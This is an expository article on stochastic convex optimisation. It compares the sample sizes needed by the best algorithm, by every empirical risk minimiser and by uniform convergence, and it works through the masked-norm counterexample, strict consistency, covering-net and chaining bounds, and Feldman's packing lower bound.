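# Uniform convergence, empirical risk minimisation and stability in stochastic convex optimisation

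## The problem and the three sample sizes to compare

Stochastic convex optimisation is the problem of minimising an expected convex loss when the underlying probability distribution is known only through a finite sample. Many tasks in statistics, machine learning and operations research take this form, including regression and the training of linear classifiers. The most common method is to minimise the average loss over the sample instead. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and optimisation researchers call it sample average approximation. Theorists study how many examples a method needs to produce a nearly optimal answer, and whether that number must grow with d, the number of coordinates in the parameter.

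The usual approach was to prove uniform convergence, meaning that the sample average is close to the expected loss at every parameter at once. *Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2009) showed that this approach can fail. It gave problems that one algorithm solves with a number of examples that does not grow with the dimension d, even though the sample average is far from the expected loss at some parameters and minimising it can select one of them. *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) and *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff, 2023) later determined how many examples uniform convergence and ERM require.

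### The setting

An example z comes from an unknown distribution D. The parameter w ranges over the unit Euclidean ball W, the set of points in d-dimensional space with length ‖w‖ at most 1. The loss f(w, z) measures how badly w does on z, and for each z separately it satisfies two conditions. It is convex, so that for all w and v in W and every α between 0 and 1

f(αw + (1−α)v, z) ≤ αf(w, z) + (1−α)f(v, z),

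and it is 1-Lipschitz, so that moving the parameter changes the loss by no more than the distance moved:

|f(w, z) − f(v, z)| ≤ ‖w − v‖.

The population risk F(w) is the expectation of f(w, z) over a fresh example z from D. The goal is to make F(w) small, but nobody can compute F without knowing D. What is available is a sample S of n independent examples z₁, …, zₙ, and with it the empirical risk

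F_S(w) = (1/n) · [f(w, z₁) + … + f(w, zₙ)].

Averaging preserves both conditions, so F and F_S are convex and 1-Lipschitz too, and each attains its minimum on the ball.

Suppose a delivery firm wants to place a depot in a circular town of radius one. An example z is a customer's address, w is the location of the depot, and the loss f(w, z) = ‖w − z‖ is the distance between them. This loss is convex because every norm is convex, and it is 1-Lipschitz by the triangle inequality. F(w) is the expected distance to the next customer, and F_S(w) is the average distance to the n known customers. If the town were a single street, the minimiser of F_S would be a median of the known addresses. If each example has d measurements instead of two coordinates, the problem is to find the centre of an unknown distribution in d dimensions, using the same loss.

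The two conditions do not restrict how the loss for one example relates to the loss for another. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, z can be an index over all convex Lipschitz functions, so that the sample is a sample of functions. The known hard problems depend on this freedom. Fixing the radius and the Lipschitz constant at 1 loses no generality because, as Feldman notes, a problem with radius R and Lipschitz constant L reduces to this one if ε/(LR) replaces the accuracy ε.

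### Excess risk and generalisation gap

Suppose an algorithm uses the sample to choose a parameter ŵ, and let w⋆ be a minimiser of F. Two errors matter. The excess risk F(ŵ) − F(w⋆) measures how much worse ŵ is than the best possible choice. The generalisation gap F(ŵ) − F_S(ŵ) is the difference between the expected loss of ŵ and its average loss on the sample, and we call the gap small when its absolute value is small.

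Neither controls the other. Take d = 1, let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let f(w, z) = |w| + Mz for a constant M. Then F(w) = |w|, and F_S(w) = |w| plus M times the average of the sampled signs.

- With M = 0, the output w = 1 has a generalisation gap of 0 and an excess risk of 1.
- With M = 10√n, the output w = 0 has an excess risk of 0 and a generalisation gap of around 10, because the average of n random signs has typical size 1/√n.

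The gap in the second line comes from a large random constant, which may seem artificial. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Koren, Livni and colleagues, 2022) constructs a convex Lipschitz problem without such a constant. In this problem, one pass of stochastic gradient descent through the sample reaches excess risk of order 1/√n, but the output's empirical risk exceeds its population risk by a constant amount.

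For an empirical risk minimiser the two errors are tied together in one direction. Write the excess risk as a sum of three differences:

F(ŵ) − F(w⋆) = [F(ŵ) − F_S(ŵ)] + [F_S(ŵ) − F_S(w⋆)] + [F_S(w⋆) − F(w⋆)].

The first bracket is the generalisation gap. If ŵ minimises F_S, the second bracket is at most zero. The third has expectation zero, since w⋆ does not depend on the sample. The expected excess risk of an ERM is therefore at most its expected generalisation gap. For algorithms that do not minimise F_S, the second bracket can be positive, so this argument does not give the bound.

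### Three sample complexities and their order

A sample complexity is the smallest sample size n that guarantees, for every distribution D, error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where the failure probability δ is a fixed number such as 1/4. *Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables* (Cheng, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) defines the three versions to compare together.

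- n_best(ε) is the smallest n at which some algorithm has excess risk at most ε. The algorithm must be the same for every D.
- n_ERM(ε) is the smallest n at which every ERM has excess risk at most ε. The word "every" matters because F_S can have many minimisers, and a rule that picks the worst of them is still an ERM.
- n_UC(ε) is the smallest n at which |F_S(w) − F(w)| ≤ ε holds for all w in W simultaneously. This is uniform convergence, and it bounds the generalisation gap of any output whatever.

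They satisfy

n_best(ε) ≤ n_ERM(ε) ≤ n_UC(ε/2).

The first inequality is immediate: an ERM is an algorithm, so if all of them succeed with n examples then at least one algorithm does. For the second, suppose F_S and F differ by at most ε/2 everywhere on the ball, and let ŵ minimise F_S. Then, in the short proof that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give,

F(ŵ) ≤ F_S(ŵ) + ε/2 ≤ F_S(w⋆) + ε/2 ≤ F(w⋆) + ε.

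The outer steps use uniform convergence at ŵ and at w⋆, and the middle step holds because ŵ minimises F_S. For an approximate ERM, whose empirical risk is within α of the minimum, the same chain holds with an extra α added to the final bound.

The second inequality has visible slack. Suppose a parameter's population risk is 0.5 above the optimum and F_S underestimates it by 0.2. This error does no harm, because the parameter's empirical risk is still higher than that of w⋆ as long as F_S is accurate at w⋆. Uniform convergence to within 0.01 would nevertheless rule the error out. It is not obvious from the proof how many examples this slack could save.

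Without a bound on the loss values, n_UC can be infinite. Adding a constant to the loss of an example changes no minimiser and no excess risk, but it can prevent uniform convergence at any fixed sample size. Cheng and colleagues consider losses that do not depend on w and equal M with probability p and 0 otherwise. Every parameter is optimal, yet F_S and F differ by M times the gap between p and the observed frequency. Since M can be arbitrarily large, no finite n is enough for all these distributions. Subtracting f(0, z) from f(w, z) solves the problem by making every loss zero at the origin. The Lipschitz condition then keeps all values between −1 and 1, because no point of the ball is further than 1 from its centre. Carmon and colleagues instead assume bounded values, which serves the same purpose.

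With losses in that range, we can apply Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent bounded variables. For any single parameter w chosen before the sample is drawn, the probability that F_S(w) and F(w) differ by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−nε²/2), which does not depend on the dimension d. Dimension can matter only because uniform convergence covers infinitely many parameters at once, or because an algorithm picks its parameter after seeing the sample.

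### Why binary classification suggested a single answer

In binary classification, the three sample sizes are nearly equal. The learner chooses from a class of functions that label points 0 or 1, and the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The class shatters a finite set of points if its functions produce every possible labelling of that set. The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. It is 1 for thresholds on a line and 4 for axis-aligned rectangles in the plane.

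Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state the central theorem that uniform convergence and learning by the best algorithm both require on the order of (V + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, where V is the VC dimension. The upper and lower bounds differ only by a constant factor. The number of examples ERM needs lies between these two sample sizes, so it has the same order. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), Talagrand's 1994 work removed the last logarithmic factor from the bound for ERM. When the best classifier in the class makes almost no errors, ERM is still slightly worse than the optimum, by logarithmic factors. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy attain the optimum with a different learner in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026).

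The sample sizes agree because a class too rich for uniform convergence is also too rich for any algorithm to learn. If the class shatters 2n points and the sample has n examples, every labelling of the points outside the sample remains possible. The observed labels therefore carry no information about those points, and every algorithm fails on some labelling. In a convex problem, learning can succeed without uniform convergence, because the sample can be enough to find one good parameter even when F_S is wrong at many others.

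Before 2009, it was reasonable to expect the same agreement in general. Alon and colleagues had extended the equivalence to regression in 1997. As Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) recount in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, Vapnik had looked for it in a setting that covers nearly all of statistical learning. The known exceptions looked trivial. For example, one could take any class, however complex, and add a single hypothesis with a lower loss than all the others on every example. ERM then picks that hypothesis and succeeds, even if uniform convergence fails. Vapnik excluded such cases with a stricter definition of success and proved the equivalence for that definition.

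When the loss depends on w only through an inner product with a bounded feature vector, as in logistic regression, uniform convergence holds at a rate of 1/√n regardless of dimension. This was another reason to hope that convexity and the Lipschitz condition alone would guarantee such a rate.

### The three answers

They are not enough. For convex 1-Lipschitz losses on the unit ball and fixed δ, the three sample complexities are as follows, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

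| Requirement | Error that the bound concerns | Error with n examples | Examples for error ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best algorithm | Excess risk | 1/√n | 1/ε² |
| Every ERM | Excess risk | d/n + 1/√n | d/ε + 1/ε² |
| Uniform convergence | Largest generalisation gap over W | √(d/n) | d/ε² |

The last two columns are equivalent, since setting the rate equal to ε and solving for n gives the sample size. For uniform convergence, √(d/n) ≤ ε gives n ≥ d/ε². The ERM rate has two terms, and it suffices to make each at most ε/2. The first requires n ≥ 2d/ε and the second n ≥ 4/ε², so n of order d/ε + 1/ε² is enough. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many examples when the rate is √(d/n), but only twice as many when it is d/n. A log n factor in the rate becomes a logarithmic factor in the sample size.

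Some papers state rates for the expected excess risk. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) does this for ERM. Excess risk is never negative, so Markov's inequality converts such a rate r(n) into a bound of r(n)/δ that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For fixed δ, this changes the rate only by a constant factor.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, if d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the best algorithm needs 10,000 examples, ERM needs about a million, and uniform convergence needs a hundred million. ERM matches the best algorithm only while d is at most about 1/ε, which here is 100.

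Cheng and colleagues prove the lower bound in the first row using a biased coin. Let z be +1 or −1, and let f(w, z) = −z·w₁, where w₁ is the first coordinate of w. The probability of +1 is either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, and the algorithm does not know which. In the first case F(w) = −2εw₁, which is smallest at w₁ = 1, and any parameter with excess risk at most ε must have w₁ ≥ 1/2. In the second case it must have w₁ ≤ −1/2. An algorithm that succeeds has therefore identified the bias of the coin. Over n tosses, the expected number of +1s differs by 2εn between the two biases, while chance moves that number by about √n/2, so telling the biases apart requires n to be at least of order 1/ε². The exact requirement is n ≥ ln(1/(2δ))/(32ε²), for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/4. The loss is linear and depends on only one coordinate, so the bound holds in every dimension. A gradient method that passes once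 through the sample attains it up to a constant.

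## The 2009 example: a learnable problem without uniform convergence

ERM cannot match the one-pass gradient method in every dimension. To show this, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues modified the problem of finding the centre of a distribution, as in the depot example, so that each data point is missing some of its coordinates. To their knowledge, this was the first learnable problem of any kind on which ERM fails.

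### The masked norm

An example is now a pair z = (x, α). The point x lies in the unit ball, and α is a list of d weights between 0 and 1, one for each coordinate. The loss is

f(w, (x, α)) = ‖α ∗ (w − x)‖ = √( Σⱼ αⱼ²(wⱼ − xⱼ)² ),

where ∗ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. In general a weight can express how reliable a measurement is, but the example needs only the weights 0 and 1. If αⱼ = 0, the measurement of coordinate j is missing and the loss does not depend on wⱼ. We can therefore think of α as a mask.

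The loss is convex in w because it is the norm of an affine function of w. It is 1-Lipschitz because multiplying coordinates by weights of at most 1 cannot make a vector longer. The one-pass gradient method therefore reaches excess risk of order 1/√n for every distribution of x and α.

Let x always be 0, and let each αⱼ independently be 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. The parameter w = 0 has loss 0 on every example, so the smallest population risk is F(0) = 0. The basis vector eⱼ, which has 1 in coordinate j and 0 elsewhere, has loss αⱼ, so F(eⱼ) = 1/2.

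Coordinate j is unseen if αⱼ = 0 in all n examples. For an unseen coordinate, F_S(eⱼ) = 0, and since no loss is negative, eⱼ is an ERM. Its excess risk is 1/2. Its generalisation gap is also 1/2, so uniform convergence fails on the same sample.

Any given coordinate is unseen with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The coordinates are independent, so the probability that none of the d coordinates is unseen is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^d ≤ exp(−d/2ⁿ),

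which is at most 1/e when d ≥ 2ⁿ. Some coordinate is then unseen with probability at least 1 − 1/e, which is above 0.63.

Take n = 20 and d = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. The probability that a particular coordinate j is unseen, meaning it is zero in all twenty samples, is about one in a million. This is consistent with Hoeffding's inequality, which implies that F_S(eⱼ) is very unlikely to be far from 1/2 for a fixed j. But there are about a million coordinates, so on average one is unseen, and an ERM may pick it. With eight times as many coordinates, the probability that at least one is unseen rises to 0.9997.

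### Why the bound is only logarithmic in d

Ten more examples almost remove the problem. With n = 30 and the same d, the expected number of unseen coordinates is 2²⁰/2³⁰, or about 0.001. Once every coordinate has appeared, any w other than 0 has a positive loss on some example in the sample, so the origin is the only minimiser of F_S and ERM gives the right answer.

For this distribution, log₂(d/δ) examples are enough for every ERM to succeed with probability 1 − δ, while log₂ d examples are not enough for a small δ. The example therefore proves that n_ERM(ε) is greater than log₂ d for every ε below 1/2, but it cannot give a much larger lower bound. Feldman points out that this logarithmic bound is implicit in the 2009 analysis. The best upper bound known at the time was of order d/ε², up to logarithmic factors. For a problem with a million parameters, the known bounds left a range from about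 twenty examples to many millions.

The bound is weak because the bad parameters eⱼ are perpendicular to one another, and d-dimensional space has only d perpendicular directions. Each eⱼ has empirical risk 0 with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the example needs about 2ⁿ of them, and therefore about 2ⁿ dimensions, to make it likely that at least one has empirical risk 0. Feldman raised the bound from log d to d by using directions that are only roughly perpendicular, of which there are exponentially many in d.

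In infinite dimensions the failure no longer depends on the sample size. Let W be the unit ball of a Hilbert space, here the space of infinite sequences whose squares have a finite sum, and let α be an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses. For any finite n there are infinitely many coordinates, each with the same positive chance of being unseen, so with probability 1 some coordinate is unseen. The basis vector for that coordinate is an ERM with an excess risk of 1/2. A unit vector spread evenly over many unseen coordinates also has an empirical risk of 0, but its population risk is higher, close to √(1/2), or about 0.71. The problem remains learnable because the gradient method's bound of 1/√n does not depend on the dimension d and still holds.

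Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that restricting ERM to a smaller ball does not repair it, because no fixed radius r works for every distribution. If x is always 0, the vector r·eⱼ for an unseen coordinate j is an ERM with an excess risk of r/2, so r must shrink to 0 as n grows. If x is always e₁, any w of length at most r has a population risk of at least (1 − r)/2, so r must approach 1. The right radius therefore depends on where the optimum is, which is not known in advance.

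### A unique minimiser that is still bad

One objection to the example so far is that ERM fails only if it chooses badly among tied minimisers. The origin also minimises the empirical risk, and a rule that picks the minimiser with the smallest norm would always choose it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remove the ties by adding a small term to the loss:

g(w, (x, α)) = ‖α ∗ (w − x)‖ + 0.01 · Σⱼ 2⁻ʲ(wⱼ − 1)².

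The new term pulls every coordinate slightly towards 1. It is strictly convex, meaning that its graph contains no straight segments, so the empirical risk now has exactly one minimiser ŵ on the ball. The Lipschitz constant stays below 1.03. We keep x = 0 and the fair-coin masks, and we write F and F_S for the risks of the new loss.

Whenever some coordinate j is unseen, ŵ lies on the boundary of the ball. Suppose instead that ‖ŵ‖ < 1. Then ŵⱼ < 1, and we can increase ŵⱼ slightly without leaving the ball. The masked norm does not change on any example in the sample, because αⱼ = 0 in all of them. The added term falls, because ŵⱼ moves closer to 1. The empirical risk therefore decreases, which contradicts the fact that ŵ minimises it.

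Every parameter on the boundary has a high population risk. A fresh mask α is independent of ŵ, and the square root of a number between 0 and 1 is at least as large as the number itself, so

F(ŵ) ≥ E √( Σⱼ αⱼŵⱼ² ) ≥ E Σⱼ αⱼŵⱼ² = ½‖ŵ‖² = ½.

At the origin only the added term remains, so F(0) ≤ 0.01. The unique ERM therefore has an excess risk of at least 0.49. In infinite dimensions this happens with probability 1 at every sample size, and no tie-breaking rule can prevent it.

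But the preference for the bad minimiser can be extremely slight. Suppose the only unseen coordinate is number 500,000 out of a million. The term pulling that coordinate towards 1 has weight 0.01 · 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is far too small to affect any ordinary computation. An optimiser that stops close to the minimum could equally return the origin.

The 2008 version of the example, by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, is less extreme in this respect. It uses a ball of radius 3 with d = 2ⁿ, and its added term is 0.1 times the p-norm of the vector with entries 1 − αⱼ − wⱼ, where p = log₂ d. The p-norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute entries. With probability above one half, there are between one and eight unseen coordinates, and the unique ERM has the value 1 in each of them. Its population risk is at least 0.5, compared with at most 0.2 at the origin. For n = 20, setting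 an unseen coordinate to 1 lowers the empirical risk by about 2 · 10⁻⁸, which is still small but large enough for a computer to detect.

Feldman found the corresponding change to the stronger, linear lower bound much harder to analyse. In 2016 it was still unknown whether that bound holds when the minimiser is unique. It was also unknown whether a bad minimiser can have an empirical risk noticeably below that of every good parameter, which would make the bad minimiser easy for an optimiser to find.

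### Strong convexity rescues ERM but not uniform convergence

A different added term has the opposite effect. Let

h(w, (x, α)) = ‖α ∗ (w − x)‖ + (λ/2)‖w‖², with λ > 0.

This loss is λ-strongly convex: it curves upwards at least as much as the quadratic (λ/2)‖w‖². Its Lipschitz constant on the unit ball is at most 1 + λ. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that for any λ-strongly convex, L-Lipschitz loss and any distribution, the ERM satisfies

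F(ŵ) − F(w⋆) ≤ 4L²/(δλn)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The reason, in short, is that replacing one example cannot move the minimiser of a strongly convex function far. The bound concerns excess risk and does not contain d. With λ = 1/2 and δ = 1/4 it equals 72/n, so 7,200 examples bring the excess risk below 0.01 even in infinite dimensions.

It would be natural to guess that the extra curvature also restores uniform convergence. It does not. Return to x = 0 and the fair-coin masks, take an unseen coordinate j, and consider the vector t·eⱼ for some t between 0 and 1. Its two risks are

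F_S(t·eⱼ) = (λ/2)t² and F(t·eⱼ) = t/2 + (λ/2)t².

The added term is the same in the empirical and population risks, so it cancels from their difference and leaves a generalisation gap of t/2. At t = 1 the gap is 1/2, as it was without the added term. In infinite dimensions the gap remains 1/2 at every sample size.

ERM still succeeds because the empirical risk of t·eⱼ, though far below its true risk, is positive, while that of the origin is 0. The inequality n_ERM(ε) ≤ n_UC(ε/2) is therefore slack here, with n_ERM(ε) finite and n_UC(ε/2) infinite.

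Uniform convergence fails in this example even among parameters close to the optimum. In many other learning problems where it fails over the whole set, it still holds near the optimum, and that is enough to analyse ERM. Here, for λ < 1 and ε ≤ 1, the vector ε·eⱼ has an excess risk of ε/2 + (λ/2)ε², which is less than ε. The neighbourhood of parameters with excess risk below ε therefore contains a vector whose gap is ε/2 for every n, so the gap can be reduced by shrinking the neighbourhood but not by collecting more data.

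The lack of uniform convergence matters in practice for approximate ERMs. Under uniform convergence, using a parameter whose empirical risk is within a of the minimum adds at most a to the excess risk. Strong convexity gives a weaker guarantee. It places such a parameter within √(2a/λ) of ŵ, and the Lipschitz condition then limits the extra excess risk to L√(2a/λ). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the square root is unavoidable. With t = √(2a/λ), the vector t·eⱼ has empirical risk within a of the minimum, but its excess risk is √(a/(2λ)) + a. For λ = 0.1 and a = 0.0005, this is about 0.05, a hundred times the optimisation error. Halving the excess risk from inexact optimisation requires minimising F_S about four times as precisely.

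Learnability, the success of every ERM and uniform convergence are equivalent in binary classification, but these two losses show that they are not equivalent in stochastic convex optimisation. In infinite dimensions, the plain masked norm is learnable, but an ERM can fail on it. Adding the strongly convex term makes every ERM succeed, although uniform convergence still fails.

### Vapnik's theorem and strict consistency

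The strongly convex example appears to contradict a well-known theorem. Vapnik (1999), in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, calls ERM consistent if both F(ŵ) and F_S(ŵ) converge in probability to the smallest population risk as n grows. This definition includes the cases Vapnik called trivial, in which one added hypothesis dominates all the others. The richness of the class alone therefore cannot characterise consistency, since adding a single hypothesis can change whether ERM is consistent.

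Strict consistency excludes them. It requires that for every number c,

inf { F_S(w) : F(w) ≥ c } → inf { F(w) : F(w) ≥ c } in probability.

In other words, if we discard every parameter with a population risk below c, the smallest empirical risk among the rest must still converge to the smallest population risk among the rest. In the trivial case, we can choose c just large enough to discard the dominating hypothesis, which leaves only the original class. If uniform convergence fails on that class, the required convergence of the smallest risks will fail for some c.

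Vapnik's theorem, which goes back to his 1989 work with Chervonenkis, applies when the population risks are bounded. For each distribution, ERM is strictly consistent exactly when the largest value of F(w) − F_S(w) over all w converges to 0 in probability. This condition, called one-sided uniform convergence, limits only how far F_S can underestimate F, because underestimating a bad parameter's risk can lead ERM to choose it.

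The surprising direction, that strict consistency implies uniform convergence, has a short proof. Finitely many levels spaced ε/2 apart cover the range of F. Suppose that F(w) − F_S(w) > ε for some w, and let c be the highest level that does not exceed F(w). Then F(w) < c + ε/2, and therefore F_S(w) < c − ε/2. Among the parameters with population risk at least c, which include w, the smallest empirical risk is therefore more than ε/2 below the smallest population risk. Strict consistency makes this unlikely at each level once n is large, and because there are only finitely many levels, it is unlikely to happen at any of them.

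The proof uses strict consistency at every level c, which is much more than ERM needs to succeed. In the strongly convex example with λ = 1/2 and c at most 1/2, the vector 2c·eⱼ for an unseen coordinate j has a population risk of c + c² and an empirical risk of c². At c = 0.1, some parameter with a population risk above 0.1 therefore has an empirical risk of only 0.01, at every sample size. Strict consistency fails, and so does one-sided uniform convergence, as the theorem requires.

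ERM is still consistent in the ordinary sense. Since F is 1.5-Lipschitz and F(0) = 0, any w with F(w) ≥ c has length at least c/1.5. The quadratic term alone gives such a w an empirical risk of at least c²/9. This is far below c but above 0, the empirical risk at the origin, so ERM never picks such a w. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that strict consistency is too strict because it rules out nontrivial problems.

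Because x is always 0, the origin has the lowest loss on every example that can occur, so this distribution can look trivial. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that they chose x = 0 only to simplify the calculation, and that x should be thought of as random with an unknown distribution. A small change to the distribution supports them. Suppose the first coordinate is never masked, and x is e₁/2 or −e₁/2 with equal probability. For λ = 1/2, the best parameter is e₁/2 on the first kind of example and −e₁/2 on the second, so no single parameter is best on every example. The excess-risk bound for strongly convex losses still applies. Uniform convergence still fails, because the other coordinates still have fair-coin masks and some of them are unseen.

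The example does count against a conclusion that Vapnik drew from the theorem. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) states that any analysis of ERM's convergence must be a "worst case analysis", governed by the parameter at which F_S underestimates F the most, and adds that this makes a "real-case" theory of ERM impossible. That follows for strict consistency but not for ordinary consistency, because the bound of 4L²/(δλn) holds without any control over the worst parameter.

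The example is also consistent with the equivalence that Alon and colleagues proved for regression. In supervised learning, the loss compares a label with a prediction made from w and the features. A typical loss is convex in w for both positive and negative labels only if the prediction is essentially both convex and concave in w, and therefore linear. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that convex problems from supervised prediction are therefore often of the inner-product type, like logistic regression, where uniform convergence holds.

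## Why uniform convergence needs a sample proportional to the dimension

The masked norm makes uniform convergence fail only when d is exponential in n, so it does not explain the sample size of order d/ε² stated earlier. A union bound over a fine grid of parameters shows that this many examples are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. Feldman showed that they are also necessary, using convex losses that behave like independent coin tosses at exponentially many points of the ball.

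Let Δ(w) = F(w) − F_S(w) be the generalisation gap at w. As before, we subtract f(0, z) from every loss, so all losses lie between −1 and 1 and Δ(0) = 0.

### Covering the ball with a net

An r-net is a finite set of points in the ball such that every point of the ball lies within distance r of one of them. To build one, choose points one at a time, each more than r away from all the earlier ones, until no further point fits. Suppose this produces N points. The balls of radius r/2 around them do not overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + r/2. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so

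N · (r/2)^d ≤ (1 + r/2)^d, and hence N ≤ (1 + 2/r)^d.

Avetisyan, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science*, give a short proof of the covering bound with explicit constants. They subtract f(w⋆, z) from the losses, whereas we subtract f(0, z). This difference affects only the constants.

Take a net of radius ε/4, which has at most (1 + 8/ε)^d points. At any single net point v, Hoeffding's inequality gives

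P(|Δ(v)| > ε/2) ≤ 2·exp(−nε²/8).

By the union bound, the probability that this happens at one or more net points is at most 2·(1 + 8/ε)^d·exp(−nε²/8). If it happens at none of them, the gap is small everywhere else too. Any w has a net point v within ε/4 of it. Moving from v to w changes F by at most ε/4 and F_S by at most ε/4, so |Δ(w)| ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. Setting the failure probability to δ and solving for n gives

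n ≥ (8/ε²) · [d·ln(1 + 8/ε) + ln(2/δ)].

With this many examples, the generalisation gap is at most ε at every parameter simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. Equivalently, the largest gap is of order √(d/n), up to a logarithmic factor.

For d = 600 and ε = 0.1, the net may have as many as 81⁶⁰⁰ points, a number with more than 1,100 digits. But the sample size is only about 2.1 million for δ = 1/4, because the union bound depends on the logarithm of the number of points. In *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026) give the general rule that estimating the expectations of M bounded functions from one sample takes on the order of (log M + log(1/δ))/ε² examples. The logarithm of the number of points in a net in d dimensions is proportional to d, so the bound on the sample size grows linearly with d.

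Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues included a version of this bound in their 2009 paper, before discussing the masked norm. Their bound on the largest gap is of order √(d·log n·log(d/δ)/n).

These proofs assume only that the losses are bounded and Lipschitz, not that they are convex, so the same sample size is enough for losses with any number of local minima. Although convex losses cannot vary so freely, the bound exceeds the sample size they need for uniform convergence by only a logarithmic factor.

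### Removing the logarithm

The factor ln(1 + 8/ε) appears because the union bound doesn't account for how the gaps at different net points are related. If two points v and v′ are a distance r apart, their losses differ by at most r on every example, so Δ(v) − Δ(v′) is an average of n independent terms of size at most about r. This average is typically no larger than about r/√n. A technique called chaining uses this fact by working with many nets at once.

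For each k = 0, 1, 2, …, take a net of radius 2⁻ᵏ, where the net for k = 0 consists of the origin alone. Given a parameter w, let vₖ be the nearest point in the k-th net. Since vₖ approaches w and Δ(0) = 0,

Δ(w) = [Δ(v₁) − Δ(v₀)] + [Δ(v₂) − Δ(v₁)] + [Δ(v₃) − Δ(v₂)] + …

The points vₖ and vₖ₋₁ are at most 3·2⁻ᵏ apart. There are at most (3·2ᵏ)^(2d) possible pairs at level k, and the logarithm of this bound is of order dk. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over these pairs limit every difference at level k to order 2⁻ᵏ·√(dk/n). The sum of 2⁻ᵏ√k over all k ≥ 1 is about 1.35, so the total over all levels is of order √(d/n), with no logarithmic factor.

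Alon and colleagues credit the method to Dudley, and it also helped to remove the logarithm in binary classification. Cheng and colleagues used a theorem of this type in 2026 to show that, for Lipschitz losses on the unit ball,

n_UC(ε) ≤ C · (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², rounded up,

where C is a constant that does not depend on d, ε, δ or the distribution. Their proof does not assume convexity either. The improvement is modest in practice, since ln(1 + 8/ε) is only about 6.7 at ε = 0.01, and they do not compute C. Its value is theoretical: the upper bound now matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

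### Feldman's packing construction

The lower bound starts from a packing, a set U of unit vectors that are all far apart from each other. Feldman uses vectors in which each coordinate is 1/√d or −1/√d, and any two have an inner product of at most 1/2. The angle between any two is therefore at least 60 degrees, and the distance between them is at least 1. At most six unit vectors can be this far apart in the plane, but the possible number grows exponentially with d.

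To see this, fix one such vector u and choose another, u′, by tossing a fair coin for the sign of each coordinate. The inner product of u and u′ is an average of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, it exceeds 1/2 with probability at most e^(−d/8). Each vector already in U therefore rules out at most a fraction e^(−d/8) of all the sign vectors. As long as U has fewer than e^(d/8) members, we can add another sign vector. We can therefore continue until U has at least e^(d/8) members, which is more than 2^(d/6).

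An example is a subset V of U, and its loss is

g_V(w) = max( 1/2, the largest ⟨u, w⟩ over all u in V ).

Here ⟨u, w⟩ is the inner product of u and w. It is linear in w, and it is 1-Lipschitz because u has length 1. A maximum of convex 1-Lipschitz functions is also convex and 1-Lipschitz, so g_V satisfies both conditions.

At a packing vector u, the loss g_V(u) depends only on whether u belongs to V. If it does, then ⟨u, u⟩ = 1 and no other member of V gives more than 1/2, so g_V(u) = 1. If it does not, every inner product in the maximum is at most 1/2, so g_V(u) = 1/2.

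The distribution chooses V by tossing a fair coin for each member of U, independently, and including the vector if the coin shows heads. Every packing vector then has population risk F(u) = 3/4. Given a sample V₁, …, Vₙ, let K_u be the number of these sets that contain u. Then

F_S(u) = 1/2 + K_u/(2n), and Δ(u) = ½ · (½ − K_u/n).

K_u is the number of heads in n fair tosses, so the empirical risk at u is a rescaled average of those tosses. Each packing vector has its own coins, so the gaps are independent. Because the loss at the origin is 1/2 for every V, no random constant contributes to the gaps.

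### The largest of exponentially many deviations

At one packing vector, the gap has a standard deviation of 1/(4√n). The largest of M independent, roughly normal variables is about √(2·ln M) standard deviations above the mean. With M = 2^(d/6) this gives

largest gap ≈ √(2·(d/6)·ln 2) / (4√n) ≈ 0.12·√(d/n).

The normal approximation is unreliable this far out in the tail, so a proof needs a direct estimate for the binomial distribution. Fix ε below 1/4. The gap at u is exactly ε when K_u = (1/2 − 2ε)n, and we ignore the rounding needed to make this a whole number. A standard lower bound on binomial coefficients gives

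P( K_u = (1/2 − 2ε)n ) ≥ (1/√(2n)) · exp(−16nε²).

Call the right-hand side p. Because the packing vectors are independent, the probability that none of them has a gap of at least ε is at most

(1 − p)^|U| ≤ exp(−p·|U|),

where |U| is the number of vectors in U. This is at most 1/e once p·|U| ≥ 1. Since |U| ≥ e^(d/8), it suffices that

16nε² + ½·ln(2n) ≤ d/8.

Both terms are at most d/16 if n ≤ d/(256ε²) and 2n ≤ e^(d/8). Then, with probability above 0.63, some packing vector has a generalisation gap of at least ε, so uniform convergence to within less than ε fails. The condition 2n ≤ e^(d/8) matters only for samples exponentially large in d. Counting the whole tail of the binomial distribution, instead of a single value of K_u, removes this condition but gives a worse constant.

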